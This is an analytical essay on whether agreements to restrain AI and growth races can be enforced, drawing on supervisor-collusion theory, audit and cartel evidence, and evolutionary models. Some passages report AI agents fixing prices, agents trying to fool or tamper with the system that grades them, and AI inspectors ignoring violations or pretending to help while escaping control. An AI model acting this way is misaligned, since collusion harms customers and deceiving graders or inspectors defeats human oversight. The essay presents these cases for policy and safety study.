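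Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, models a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In one example, a factory owner sees how many pieces a worker delivers but not how many are faulty, so an engineer checks a sample. If the owner can see every payment, a fixed wage keeps the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, a fixed wage no longer works. In the extreme case, the engineer can always understate the faults and the owner never gets any other information about quality. No contract can then make the engineer report honestly, so the owner gains nothing by hiring one.

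The owner is better off if the supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it, as Tirole assumed in a version published in 1986. The owner can then get honest reports by paying the supervisor at least as much to report evidence as the violator would pay to suppress it.

In a treaty, the member states are the principal, the inspector is the supervisor, and a state or laboratory is the agent. Let S be what a report costs the violator. If the report stops the violation in time, S is the gain from cheating plus the penalty. Bribes lose some of their value because the inspector has to conceal them, so suppose that each unit paid is worth only k to the inspector. The inspector reports honestly if the reward w satisfies

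w ≥ kS.

Back-checks, in which a second inspector revisits some sites, lower the reward needed. If a back-check exposes a hidden violation with probability c, the violator will pay at most (1 − c)S for silence, since it may be caught anyway. The inspector also risks a loss J, such as a career. The condition becomes

w ≥ k(1 − c)S − cJ.

The table uses k = 0.5, c = 20% and J = 50.

| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Reward needed without back-checks | Reward needed with back-checks |
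|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 525 | 410 |
| 10 | 500 | 255 | 194 |

The inspector's required reward rises with the gain from cheating because a violator with more to lose can offer a larger bribe. When the gain is 10, the fine can cover the reward. When the gain is 1,000, the fine covers less than a tenth of it, and back-checks help only a little. Larger fines deter cheating, but they also raise the bribe a violator would pay to avoid them.

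Large rewards tempt inspectors to invent violations, so a treaty should pay only for evidence that they cannot forge. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) finds that in one model, possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, which cannot be forged. A signed record of a computer's activity is closer to hard information than an inspector's opinion that a laboratory's next system will be dangerous. A violator may also pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this case to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. The inspector then has no evidence to hide, and only a repeat inspection or a record of the visit would reveal the deal.

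Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. For example, a laboratory could promise an inspector a well-paid job in two years. People who deal with each other for a long time can trust such promises more easily, which is one reason Tirole gives for using outside consultants and rotating civil servants. But rotation has a drawback in AI, where an inspector may need months to understand a laboratory's systems.

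### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit, and it used to let them choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed these incentives for a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

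Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement.

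Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Under a treaty, too, accurate reports change conduct only if someone acts on them.

Under the old system, an audit firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the readings properly. The new fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. That 17,500-rupee difference was more than the lowest price of a whole report under the old system. This fits Tirole's condition but does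 not test it, because nobody measured the most a factory would have paid for a false reading.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. It also lasted only two years and involved small sums. Above all, it relied on outsiders to choose the auditors and run the pool. States could imitate this by paying fixed dues in advance and choosing inspectors by public lottery, but a powerful state could refuse an inspector or stop paying.

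### How long secret agreements last

Firms that agree to slow down resemble the cartels that Olson discussed, whose members are tempted to cheat and whose restraint benefits outsiders. Competition law may forbid both, even though a cartel harms its customers and a safety agreement may protect them. Illegal cartels have to hide from an enforcer, so their history shows how long rivals can keep a secret.

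*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, and a third of those that lasted more than five years lasted more than ten. Most had few members, though one shipping cartel had 35.

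Almost 80% of the 81 cartels ended when authorities intervened. About a sixth had already broken up through cheating or outside competition, a rate of roughly 2% per year of operation. If this were the only risk and the rate stayed constant, an agreement would have about a 35% chance of lasting fifty years. It would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting 471 years, the time growers needed to reach half of all resources in the growth calculation.

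Even the 2% is probably too low, because some of the cartels that authorities ended were already failing. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in methionine and methylglucamine. A large producer had refused to join the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices, while the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market. When Rhône-Poulenc was under investigation for a third cartel, in vitamins, it confessed to the methionine cartel but did not mention the methylglucamine one. The sample also leaves out cartels that fell apart before any authority noticed them, but it leaves out cartels that have never been caught too, and their average life is unknown.

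Cartels that lasted tended to avoid the price wars in Green and Porter's model. About a third of cartels compensated members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may have destroyed them, or they may have retaliated because they were already in trouble. Either way, a pacing agreement would probably benefit from a routine way to correct small differences in progress before anyone calls them cheating.

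### Paying conspirators to confess

In 1993 the US Department of Justice began promising automatic amnesty from criminal fines and prison to the first cartel member who confessed before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

Amnesty programmes work by making conspirators distrust one another. Suppose a cartel is worth 40 to a member over its remaining life, the fine is 100, and the first to confess pays nothing. If q is the chance that another member is about to confess, staying silent is worth 40(1 − q) − 100q. This is negative when q is above about 29%, so a member who thinks q is higher than that does better to confess first. Without an amnesty, confessing would guarantee the fine, so every member would stay silent.

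The measured effects are less clear than the logic. In the international sample, cartels became significantly more likely to break up after 1995, but authorities expanded their enforcement in several ways around then. Cartels in that sample that ended through an amnesty application had lasted 10.3 years on average. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) analyses more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and reports no significant impact from the stronger amnesty policy.

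An inspection agency could offer the same deal to its own staff. An inspector who admitted to taking a bribe would go free and collect a reward, while the laboratory that paid it would face the full penalty. The laboratory could then never be sure that the inspector would stay silent. This is harder among states because no court can reliably protect an official who exposes his own government.

An enforcer should therefore expect that a laboratory and its inspectors, or several laboratories together, could keep a secret for years. Many such secrets would probably come out, but perhaps too late, because a conspiracy that lasted 8.1 years would leave plenty of time to build a decisive lead in AI.

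### Safety limits that keep out newcomers

Firms may not need to hide anything if they can influence the rules. *Jean Tirole* (2014), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, describes regulatory capture as collusion between regulatory agencies and the firms they regulate. Among other things, established firms want regulators to protect them from newcomers. In Levenstein and Suslow's international sample, 36% of cartels tried to keep newcomers out, for instance by refusing to license technology or starting price wars against them.

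A safety rule can legally protect established firms from competition. Suppose the rule requires every AI developer to spend 50 a year on tests. An established firm that earns 1,000 can easily pay, but a newcomer that expects to earn 40 stays out. If the newcomer would have taken 100 a year from the established firm, the rule leaves that firm 50 a year better off, whether or not the tests make anyone safer.

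Critics raised this danger after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety work could catch up. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that the largest AI companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models. He suggests that a moratorium would rescue them by eliminating the competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and another critic, Horowitz, as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

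The companies' interest is clear, though Doctorow's account of their finances fits some of them better than others. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want the ranking to stay as it is. But a rule can enrich a company and still be necessary, so the company's motive is weak evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

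Fudenberg and Koh's model is a partial reply, because firms in it sometimes slow down even though it has no government for them to capture. But the model does not include new firms, so it cannot show whether established firms would try to exclude them.

Karpf distrusts Amodei's plan but also thinks that an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison of METR, an organisation that would monitor Anthropic from outside, to bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. On this view, the risk of capture is a reason to take enforcement away from the industry rather than to abandon it.

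Tirole's work with Jean-Jacques Laffont on telephone networks suggests one way to tell whether a rule is sincere or meant to protect an incumbent from competition. A company that owns a network may exaggerate the cost of letting competitors use it. If it serves its own customers over the same network, the exaggeration also makes its own service look expensive, so the regulator will restrict that service too. The company can exaggerate freely if competitors need separate new connections, because the claim then doesn't make its own service look expensive.

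By the same reasoning, a laboratory hurts itself by exaggerating the danger if it is asking for a limit on its own most capable systems, but not if it is asking for costly licences for newcomers. This way of judging requests is imperfect, since a limit that binds the leader may also preserve its lead. A regulator could reduce the harm to small firms by paying for their tests, and could set an expiry date so that the rule ends unless someone shows it is still needed.

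Excluded firms can also help the enforcer. When producers of insulated pipes tried to drive a competitor, Powerpipe, out of business, it complained to the European Commission. A newcomer shut out by a captured regulator has a similar reason to look for evidence of collusion, but also to make false accusations.

### An enforcer that lives off growth

Hanson expects enforcers to decay as they age. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a government that could remain perfectly efficient while its interests changed. Replacing human workers with machines would weaken a government's selfish reason to look after its people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

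The incentives shift as automation changes where the state's revenue comes from. Suppose workers produce 60 units and machines 40, and the state takes 30% of both. It collects 18 from workers and 12 from machines. After decades of automation, workers produce 20 and machines 980, so the state collects 6 from workers and 294 from machines.

| Effect on the state's revenue | Before automation | After automation |
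|---|---|---|
| Workers lose half of their output | −9, or 30% of revenue | −3, or 1% of revenue |
| A safety rule cuts machine output by 1% | −0.12, or 0.4% of revenue | −2.94, or 1% of revenue |

Before automation, ruining the workers would cost the state 75 times as much as the safety rule, but afterwards the two cost about the same. The state now pays for every restriction on machines out of its own budget. If it had promised other states to limit growth, it would have an increasing reason to interpret that promise loosely, even though nobody had bribed it.

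Kulveit and colleagues argue that people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants, because owners who insist on human workers or close supervision fall behind those who do not. The loss could be hard to notice, since people might grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic power shrank, much as the slower actors did in the growth calculation.

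The main objection is that revenue is only one of the ties between a state and its people. Voters who see the change coming could protect their rights in law and acquire public shares in the machines while they still have the power. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it stayed one while saving much of the income in a public fund. Several Gulf monarchies with similar wealth never became democracies. This suggests that institutions matter a great deal if they are in place before the money arrives.

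Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that people may notice what is happening, but expect companies to spend part of their growing wealth on shifting laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Norway is also an incomplete test, because it still needs Norwegians to work, serve in the army and run the government. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people. The mechanism is plausible, but its strength is unknown. That is a reason to settle who owns the machines, and who votes on their use, before governments depend on them.

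### Collusion between AI systems

AI systems may eventually do both the inspections and the work being inspected. The closest economic evidence on whether such systems would collude comes from software that sets prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one undercut the other, both charged less for a while and then returned to high prices. Two sellers captured roughly 85% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, and four captured about 56%. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn these strategies.

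Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns, so the evidence is indirect.

Language models need much less practice to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised its competitors into fixing prices. The model had been told to do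 whatever it took to maximise its final balance.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which teams of AI agents coordinated badly, because collusion can require less coordination than teamwork. Sharing a clinic calendar requires agents to exchange many facts and divide up work, while keeping prices high mostly requires each seller not to undercut the others. Ignoring a violation is also simple. An AI inspector might learn to do it without making any deal with the system it was inspecting, if lenient reports led to fewer disputes and better ratings.

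Collusion of this kind would be hard to prosecute in the usual way. There may be no meetings or messages to find, and offering amnesty for confessions is useless if no human knows what the software has learned. But investigators can test software repeatedly under controlled conditions, which they cannot do with executives. They can copy a pricing program, show it a rival's price cut a thousand times and record whether it retaliates. They could likewise give an AI inspector the same violation many times, changing only which company appears to be responsible or what the inspector would gain by not reporting it. These tests work only if investigators can obtain the actual system and it cannot detect that it is being tested.

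### Testing inspectors with real temptation

Daley and others recommend trials with hidden sites, which would measure whether honest inspectors can find violations. A separate trial should measure whether inspectors report what they find. The organisers would plant a known number of violations and let the violators offer inspectors real money for silence. The inspectors would have agreed in advance to take part in such a study, and they could keep the money unless a back-check exposed them.

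The trial should also measure the effect of each part of the Gujarat package separately. For each audit, the organisers would draw separate lots to decide whether the laboratory chose the inspector, whether the laboratory paid, whether a back-check was possible and whether an honest report earned a reward. They could add an amnesty for inspectors who confessed. If 29% of reports were false without one of these safeguards, a trial of about 250 independent audits, half with the safeguard and half without, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 14.5%. AI inspectors could carry out thousands of such audits cheaply, some on systems from their own developer and others on a competitor's.

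The organisers should then raise the bribes step by step and find the smallest reward that keeps most inspectors honest at each level. Tirole's condition implies that this reward rises in proportion to the violator's stake. If it rose faster, or if some inspectors took modest bribes whatever the reward, a treaty could not rely on inspectors' pay to protect a limit that a cheat would gain 1,000 by breaking. If the rewards did keep inspectors honest, the result would be harder to interpret, because no experiment could offer a bribe worth as much as a decisive lead in AI.

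## Whether restraint can survive actors who want growth for its own sake

Honest inspectors and credible penalties can sustain an agreement only if its members prefer it to unrestrained competition. Actors who want growth for its own sake, the hardest of Carlsmith's cases, may not have that preference.

### Why bargaining fails with growth-seekers

Suppose two civilisations are spreading through space, one to create happy lives and the other to make paperclips. Each galaxy they reach holds 100 units of resources. They can use 10 units to send probes to the next galaxy, or burn 90 to make the probes slightly faster. If only one side burns the extra fuel, it reaches more galaxies first. If both do, neither gains an advantage, and each has 10 units left to use in every galaxy instead of 90. Both would gain by agreeing to go slower, even though they want different things. Carlsmith is optimistic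 that coordination can prevent much of this waste.

A growth-seeker in the paperclip-maker's place would want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. The agreement would save 80 units per galaxy, but the growth-seeker would have no other use for them. It would also willingly keep building weapons, so its rival in an arms race would have to keep up or yield. Carlsmith compares offering a growth-seeker restraint to cooperating with a leopard.

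Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair because, of all possible values, it picks the ones that ruin the bargain. The process that produces future competitors might never produce an actor that wants growth for its own sake.

### What threats and partial deals can still do

A growth-seeker may still accept some deals, depending on what it wants. Suppose a growth-seeker and a civilisation that wants happy lives can reach 100 galaxies between them. If they race, each side gets 50, but the civilisation that wants happy lives can use only a tenth of each galaxy, so its share is worth 5 whole galaxies to it. It could instead offer the growth-seeker 60 galaxies if both sides go slowly. It would then keep 40 and use nine tenths of each, which is worth 36. The growth-seeker would get 60 instead of 50, so it gains too if it cares about how much it ends up controlling. If it cares about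 speed itself, extra territory can't make up for slowing down, so it would refuse the deal.

Threats can work for the same reason. A large enough risk of losing resources deters a growth-seeker as it would anyone else. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) describes how an advanced civilisation might protect whole star systems by threatening to destroy its own resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then lose whatever it had spent on the invasion. Sandberg notes that this fails if the invader wants something other than resources. The threat would therefore deter a growth-seeker that wants to own things, but not one that mainly wants its rivals gone.

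Growth-seekers are still harder to restrain than other actors. Shame and the loss of luxuries don't deter them, so every penalty has to reduce their growth. They also have no interest in the agreement's purpose and will exploit any lapse in enforcement, while an ordinary member might not, because it likes the world the agreement protects. If enforcement has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, the chance of at least one lapse in 300 years is about 95%.

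That leaves other actors with three options. They can prevent anyone from creating growth-seekers, contain them with limits on things like reproduction and weapons, or outgrow them. Outgrowing them means competing as hard as they do, as Shulman recommends, and using up nearly as many resources until the competition ends. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a lot of prevention and containment, but this frightens him because whoever does it must be able to stop new kinds of actor from arising anywhere.

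### The colonisation race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models an uncoordinated race to colonize space. In the model, probes called "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies from local resources and launch more seeds. An empty oasis belongs to whoever lands first. Colonists vary in what they want, and each colony decides for itself.

Suppose a seed takes 20 years to fly ten light-years at half the speed of light, and the colony it founds builds for 30 years before launching its own seeds. The frontier then advances by 0.2 light-years a year. Colonists who spend one extra year at every stop on something they enjoy cover ten light-years in 51 years instead of 50. After 10,000 years they are 39 light-years behind, or almost four stops. The only colonists at the frontier by then are those whose ancestors never took the extra year, and they have already claimed the best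 oases.

Selection also uses up any spare capacity to reproduce. Let R be a colony's resources, C the cost of a seed and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. The number of new colonies it founds is

G = R / (C × A).

If G were 2, colonists could give up half of their surviving seeds to go faster without dying out, and those who did would pull ahead. The fastest strategy with G of at least 1 therefore wins at the frontier. Hanson finds that G ends up at exactly 1, so a colony that launches a thousand seeds loses 999 of them.

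Colonists who fall behind the frontier keep its habits and hurry to catch up, so few stay to build anything that lasts. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, is less bleak about what happens after the colonization frontier has passed. If colonists leave a few people behind at some oases, the empty region soon fills up. Selection only weakly disfavors leaving them, because doing so hardly slows the rest. Hanson also assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Those who stay could therefore keep what they hold and might value almost anything. This fits Shulman's argument that patient actors can expand first and use their resources for other ends later, provided they bring their other values with them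 and don't act on them too soon.

Hanson's conclusions about the frontier depend on strong assumptions: that technology has stopped improving, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, and that seeds make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work. In 2008 he gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Sandberg questions the short hops. Probes that cross directly to other galaxies would go through few generations. Dust, radiation and the speed of light also limit how much speed extra fuel can add, so even a very fast expansion need not waste a large part of the reachable universe. Sandberg allows an exception for rivals already at the speed limit, who may launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of winning.

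In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Wei Dai suggests that if large regions were coordinated, the pressure for speed would apply only at their borders, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubts the interiors would stay that way for long, but says someone would have to build a model to find out.

A majority may be able to outgrow a growth-seeker. Sandberg finds that if each side can see the other's plans, the side with more resources can send the same probes to the same places and get there first. But it can still lose if it plans poorly. In one example, a group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to send probes directly to a target 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group's probes would take 361 years by the direct route. But if that group first gathers resources nearby and then launches faster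 probes, it reaches the target after 214 years, before the richer group.

Any agreement about space would have to come early. Hanson describes a crucial era that begins when competitive colonisation becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away, but once growth slows, the fastest colonists are soon too far away to threaten or reward. Sandberg likewise warns of major waste if civilisations lose contact before setting good ground rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could bring races for resources in space much sooner than most people think, and recommends starting work now on a legal framework for claims to those resources.

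### How means turn into ends

Growth-seekers can develop from ordinary actors, who want money and power for other purposes. Those who come to want money and power for their own sake may gain more of both, so Carlsmith expects a steady pressure in that direction, with many partial growth-seekers along the way.

An equation from evolutionary theory separates the two ways this can happen. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for biological populations, but it applies to anything that grows at different rates. Let z measure how much an actor values growth for its own sake, from 0 to 1, and let f be the factor by which its resources grow in a year. If f̄ is the average of f, and all averages count actors in proportion to their resources, then

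change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z within each actor.

The covariance term measures selection and is positive if actors with a higher z grow faster. The other term covers actors who change their minds or choose successors unlike themselves.

Suppose a large charity has two equally rich divisions. One is run by people who care only about the charity's purpose and grows at 2% a year, while the other is run by people who value growth for its own sake and grows at 3%. Selection raises the share of the charity's wealth run by the second group by about 0.24 percentage points a year. If 1% of the purpose-minded managers also come to value growth for its own sake each year, perhaps because the charity promotes people for it, that adds about 0.5 points. Conversion then has about twice the effect of selection, so a charity that worried only about its faster-growing division would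 miss most of the problem.

Remedies also follow from the equation. A charity can remove the selection term by giving each division a fixed share of the budget, however fast it grows. It can counter conversion by promoting people for what they achieve with the money. Law can also help, for example by requiring American private foundations to generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so they can't simply accumulate wealth. But each remedy slows the charity's growth, so selection returns among charities, as it did among countries in Bostrom's argument.

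### Selection among AI systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks made an early case that competition would produce selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, with or without selfish intention. He argued that companies keep and copy the systems that get the most done. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less scrupulous system spreads. This could happen quickly because AI generations can be very short.

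Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that selection becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed from above. People choose which systems to train and copy, and they can choose obedient ones. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry adds that another common argument, that almost any capable agent would seek power as a means to its goals, relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and flattering, and that nothing in this process would make it want to dominate.

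These replies are convincing for systems whose users want a polite assistant, but weaker where the user is competing for growth, because the most useful system may be the one that helps that user expand most ruthlessly. The result can be a growth-seeking organisation even if the AI doesn't want anything. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that although training is the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems, competition with other adaptive agents could add to it.

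Harris later tested the argument with a mathematical model in which AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets. Fitness, meaning how successfully a system reproduces, need not increase, since a system may design worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some chance of starting a line of copies like itself, fitness approaches the highest level that the systems can reach. The traits that selection favours depend on how people allocate computing power. If real ability and deceiving human judges both add to a system's fitness, selection favours both. Harris therefore suggests rewarding systems for objective results rather than for impressing people.

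*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when AI systems that spend resources on helping people can survive competition with systems that don't. Benefits to humanity in general are not enough to sustain helpful systems, because selfish systems enjoy those benefits too. Helping gives systems an advantage if systems of the same type tend to fail together and people then repair those that have been helpful. This advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems were helpful, or if the systems learn to repair themselves.

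Punishment for selfishness can be too strong. In one example, a system loses 10% of its growth by helping people, 15% by pretending to help, and 20% by escaping human control. Inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Selection favours genuine help only if the penalty for selfishness is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Openly selfish systems grow faster than honest ones if the penalty is smaller, and pretenders do if it is larger, because honest systems then lose so much growth to mistaken penalties.

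There is some evidence of pretending. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The agents pursued a score in ways their developers did not intend, which is different from wanting growth, but their behavior makes it harder to believe that selection for usefulness produces only obedience.

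Control may also have no lasting effect. Suppose people stop both punishing selfish systems and favouring helpful ones. If helping reduces growth by 5% per AI generation, and a human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

### A model with a tipping point

A simple model can combine these pressures. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Restrained actors hold a share x of all resources, and violators hold the rest. Unrestrained conduct makes violators grow s percentage points a year faster, while paying for enforcement costs restrained actors c points. Enforcement slows violators by kx points, so it is stronger when restrained actors hold more. The restrained share then changes at the rate

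dx/dt = x(1 − x)(kx − s − c).

With s = 1, c = 1 and k = 4, the last bracket is zero when x is 0.5. If restrained actors hold 80% of resources, enforcement slows violators by 3.2 points. This is more than the 2 points restrained actors lose by holding back and contributing to enforcement, so their share grows. If they hold 40%, enforcement slows violators by only 1.6 points, and their share shrinks. Full restraint and no restraint are both stable, as all-safe and all-unsafe play were in the race experiment, and 50% is the tipping point between them.

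In general, the tipping point is at (s + c)/k. If k is less than s + c, there is no tipping point and restraint cannot last. With k at 1.5, for example, even a lone violator grows half a point faster than everyone else. A tax like Bostrom's works by raising k.

Change near the tipping point is very slow. When restrained actors hold a 51% share, it grows by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year, so no one could tell from statistics which way the world was heading. From 60%, they need about 320 years to reach 99%. In the meantime, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of humans and AI systems from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the AI systems' failures. In 52% of the runs, the systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for people to keep flourishing. In some others, the AI population grew too quickly and humanity declined.

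The model assumes that every restrained actor pays for enforcement. In practice some would obey the rules and leave the paying to others. Suppose only a fraction p of restrained actors pay. Then k falls from 4 to 4p, the average cost falls from 1 to p, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4px − 1 − p).

Actors who obey without paying grow one percentage point a year faster than those who pay, so p falls over time. The table starts with 95% paying and almost no violators.

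| Year | Restrained actors who pay | Largest share of violators that enforcement can push back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | 87% | 46% |
| 200 | 72% | 40% |
| 300 | 49% | 24% |
| 350 | 36% | 6% |

After about 364 years, enforcement can no longer reduce violators' share of resources, however small that share is. People might not notice, because almost everyone is still obeying the rules. If a new technology suddenly gave violators 10% of all resources in year 200, their share would start to fall. If this happened in year 350, their share would rise, slowly at first, until they held nearly everything. People would blame the technology, even though the same shock would have done little harm 150 years earlier.

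Lo and Zhao find a similar weakness. People who do the work of identifying and supporting helpful AI systems grow in number more slowly than people who leave it to others. If everyone shares the benefits equally, these supporters eventually disappear, and nothing then rewards AI systems for being helpful. Supporters can survive if they get enough extra benefit, but only once there are enough of them to influence how AI systems behave.

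An agreement should therefore check whether members pay their dues as carefully as it checks whether they follow its rules. In the model, a penalty that cuts non-payers' growth by at least one point a year removes their advantage. Collecting dues automatically as a condition of membership would be safer than relying on the remaining payers to punish the others, because that punishment would weaken as the number of payers fell.

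### Five outcomes and what would end each

The same model helps to compare five possible worlds:

| Outcome | After a small disturbance | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal enforced agreement | Returns to full restraint | Members stop paying, or cheating becomes much more profitable |
| Dominant coalition | Keeps gaining on outsiders | The coalition splits |
| Balance of power under defence advantage | Stays wherever the disturbance left it | A weapon that makes conquest cheap |
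| Open racing | Returns to racing | Most actors switch to restraint together, or a disaster |
| World of growth-seekers | Returns to growth-seeking | Growth runs out, or an outside power intervenes |

A universal agreement is stable as long as enforcement is strong enough, but an invention that makes cheating more advantageous can destroy it even if no member has cheated before. With k at 4 and c at 1, enforcement fails if the advantage of cheating rises from 1 point a year to more than 3. Members who expect new inventions need a way to strengthen penalties quickly, but a growth-seeking member would have a strong incentive to delay the increase.

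A dominant coalition may be the most practical way to contain growth-seekers because it doesn't need outsiders to agree. A coalition with 70% of all resources is above the tipping point and would reduce the outsiders' share to 1% in about 240 years. If it split into two equal blocs that no longer enforced the rules together, each would have only 35%, and the outsiders would start to gain on both. Outsiders can see this too, so a growth-seeker might do better to offer half the coalition a good deal than to fight all of it.

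When defence has a strong advantage, actors can keep what they have without enforcement, so k and c can both be zero. Faster growers still gain share while there are unclaimed resources. If restrained actors start with a 90% share and the scramble for these resources lasts a century, they end up with about 77%. Shares then stop changing, but nothing would restore any share an actor later lost, so repeated small losses would add up.

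Open racing is stable even if every racer hates it. An actor with 1% of resources that tried to restrain itself and enforce the rules alone would grow almost 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest. To end the race, actors with more than half of all resources must switch to restraint at about the same time, and each needs to expect the others to do so. The chance to switch may not last, because racing can change what the racers want. If each year 1% of those who still want to stop come to value growth for its own sake, fewer than half of the racers would want to stop after 69 years, and a majority for restraint could no longer form.

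In a world of growth-seekers, resources may be divided just as they would be under open racing, but nobody wants to leave the race. Particular growth-seekers may still rise and fall, since one that wins in one environment can lose in another. A newcomer with other aims would have to match their growth until it had enough resources to protect itself. The race's most likely natural end is a physical limit, when nothing is left to claim. Extra speed then no longer brings an advantage, selection weakens, and Hanson's colonists who stayed behind may have room to live in other ways. How they use that room depends on which values their ancestors kept through the race.

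## What past and present agreements to hold back have shown

Real agreements offer a check on these models, because states have several times promised one another to give up something that might have brought an advantage. Four of the best-known cases differ widely in what a cheat could gain and in how easily others could notice:

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Main actors | Visibility of cheating | Penalty | Duration |
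|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Small | Nearly 200 states, few large producers | High, though slow | Loss of trade and aid | Since 1989 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large | Five naval powers | High for the number of battleships, lower for their weight | Rivals build more ships | 1923 to 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Uncertain | Nearly 190 states, few with large programmes | Very low | A complaint to the UN Security Council | Since 1975 |
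| US–Russian nuclear limits | Modest | Two | High for missiles and bombers | The rival builds more weapons | 1972 to 2026, with gaps |

### The ozone treaty and the CFC-11 mystery

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it several times. They have since phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls.

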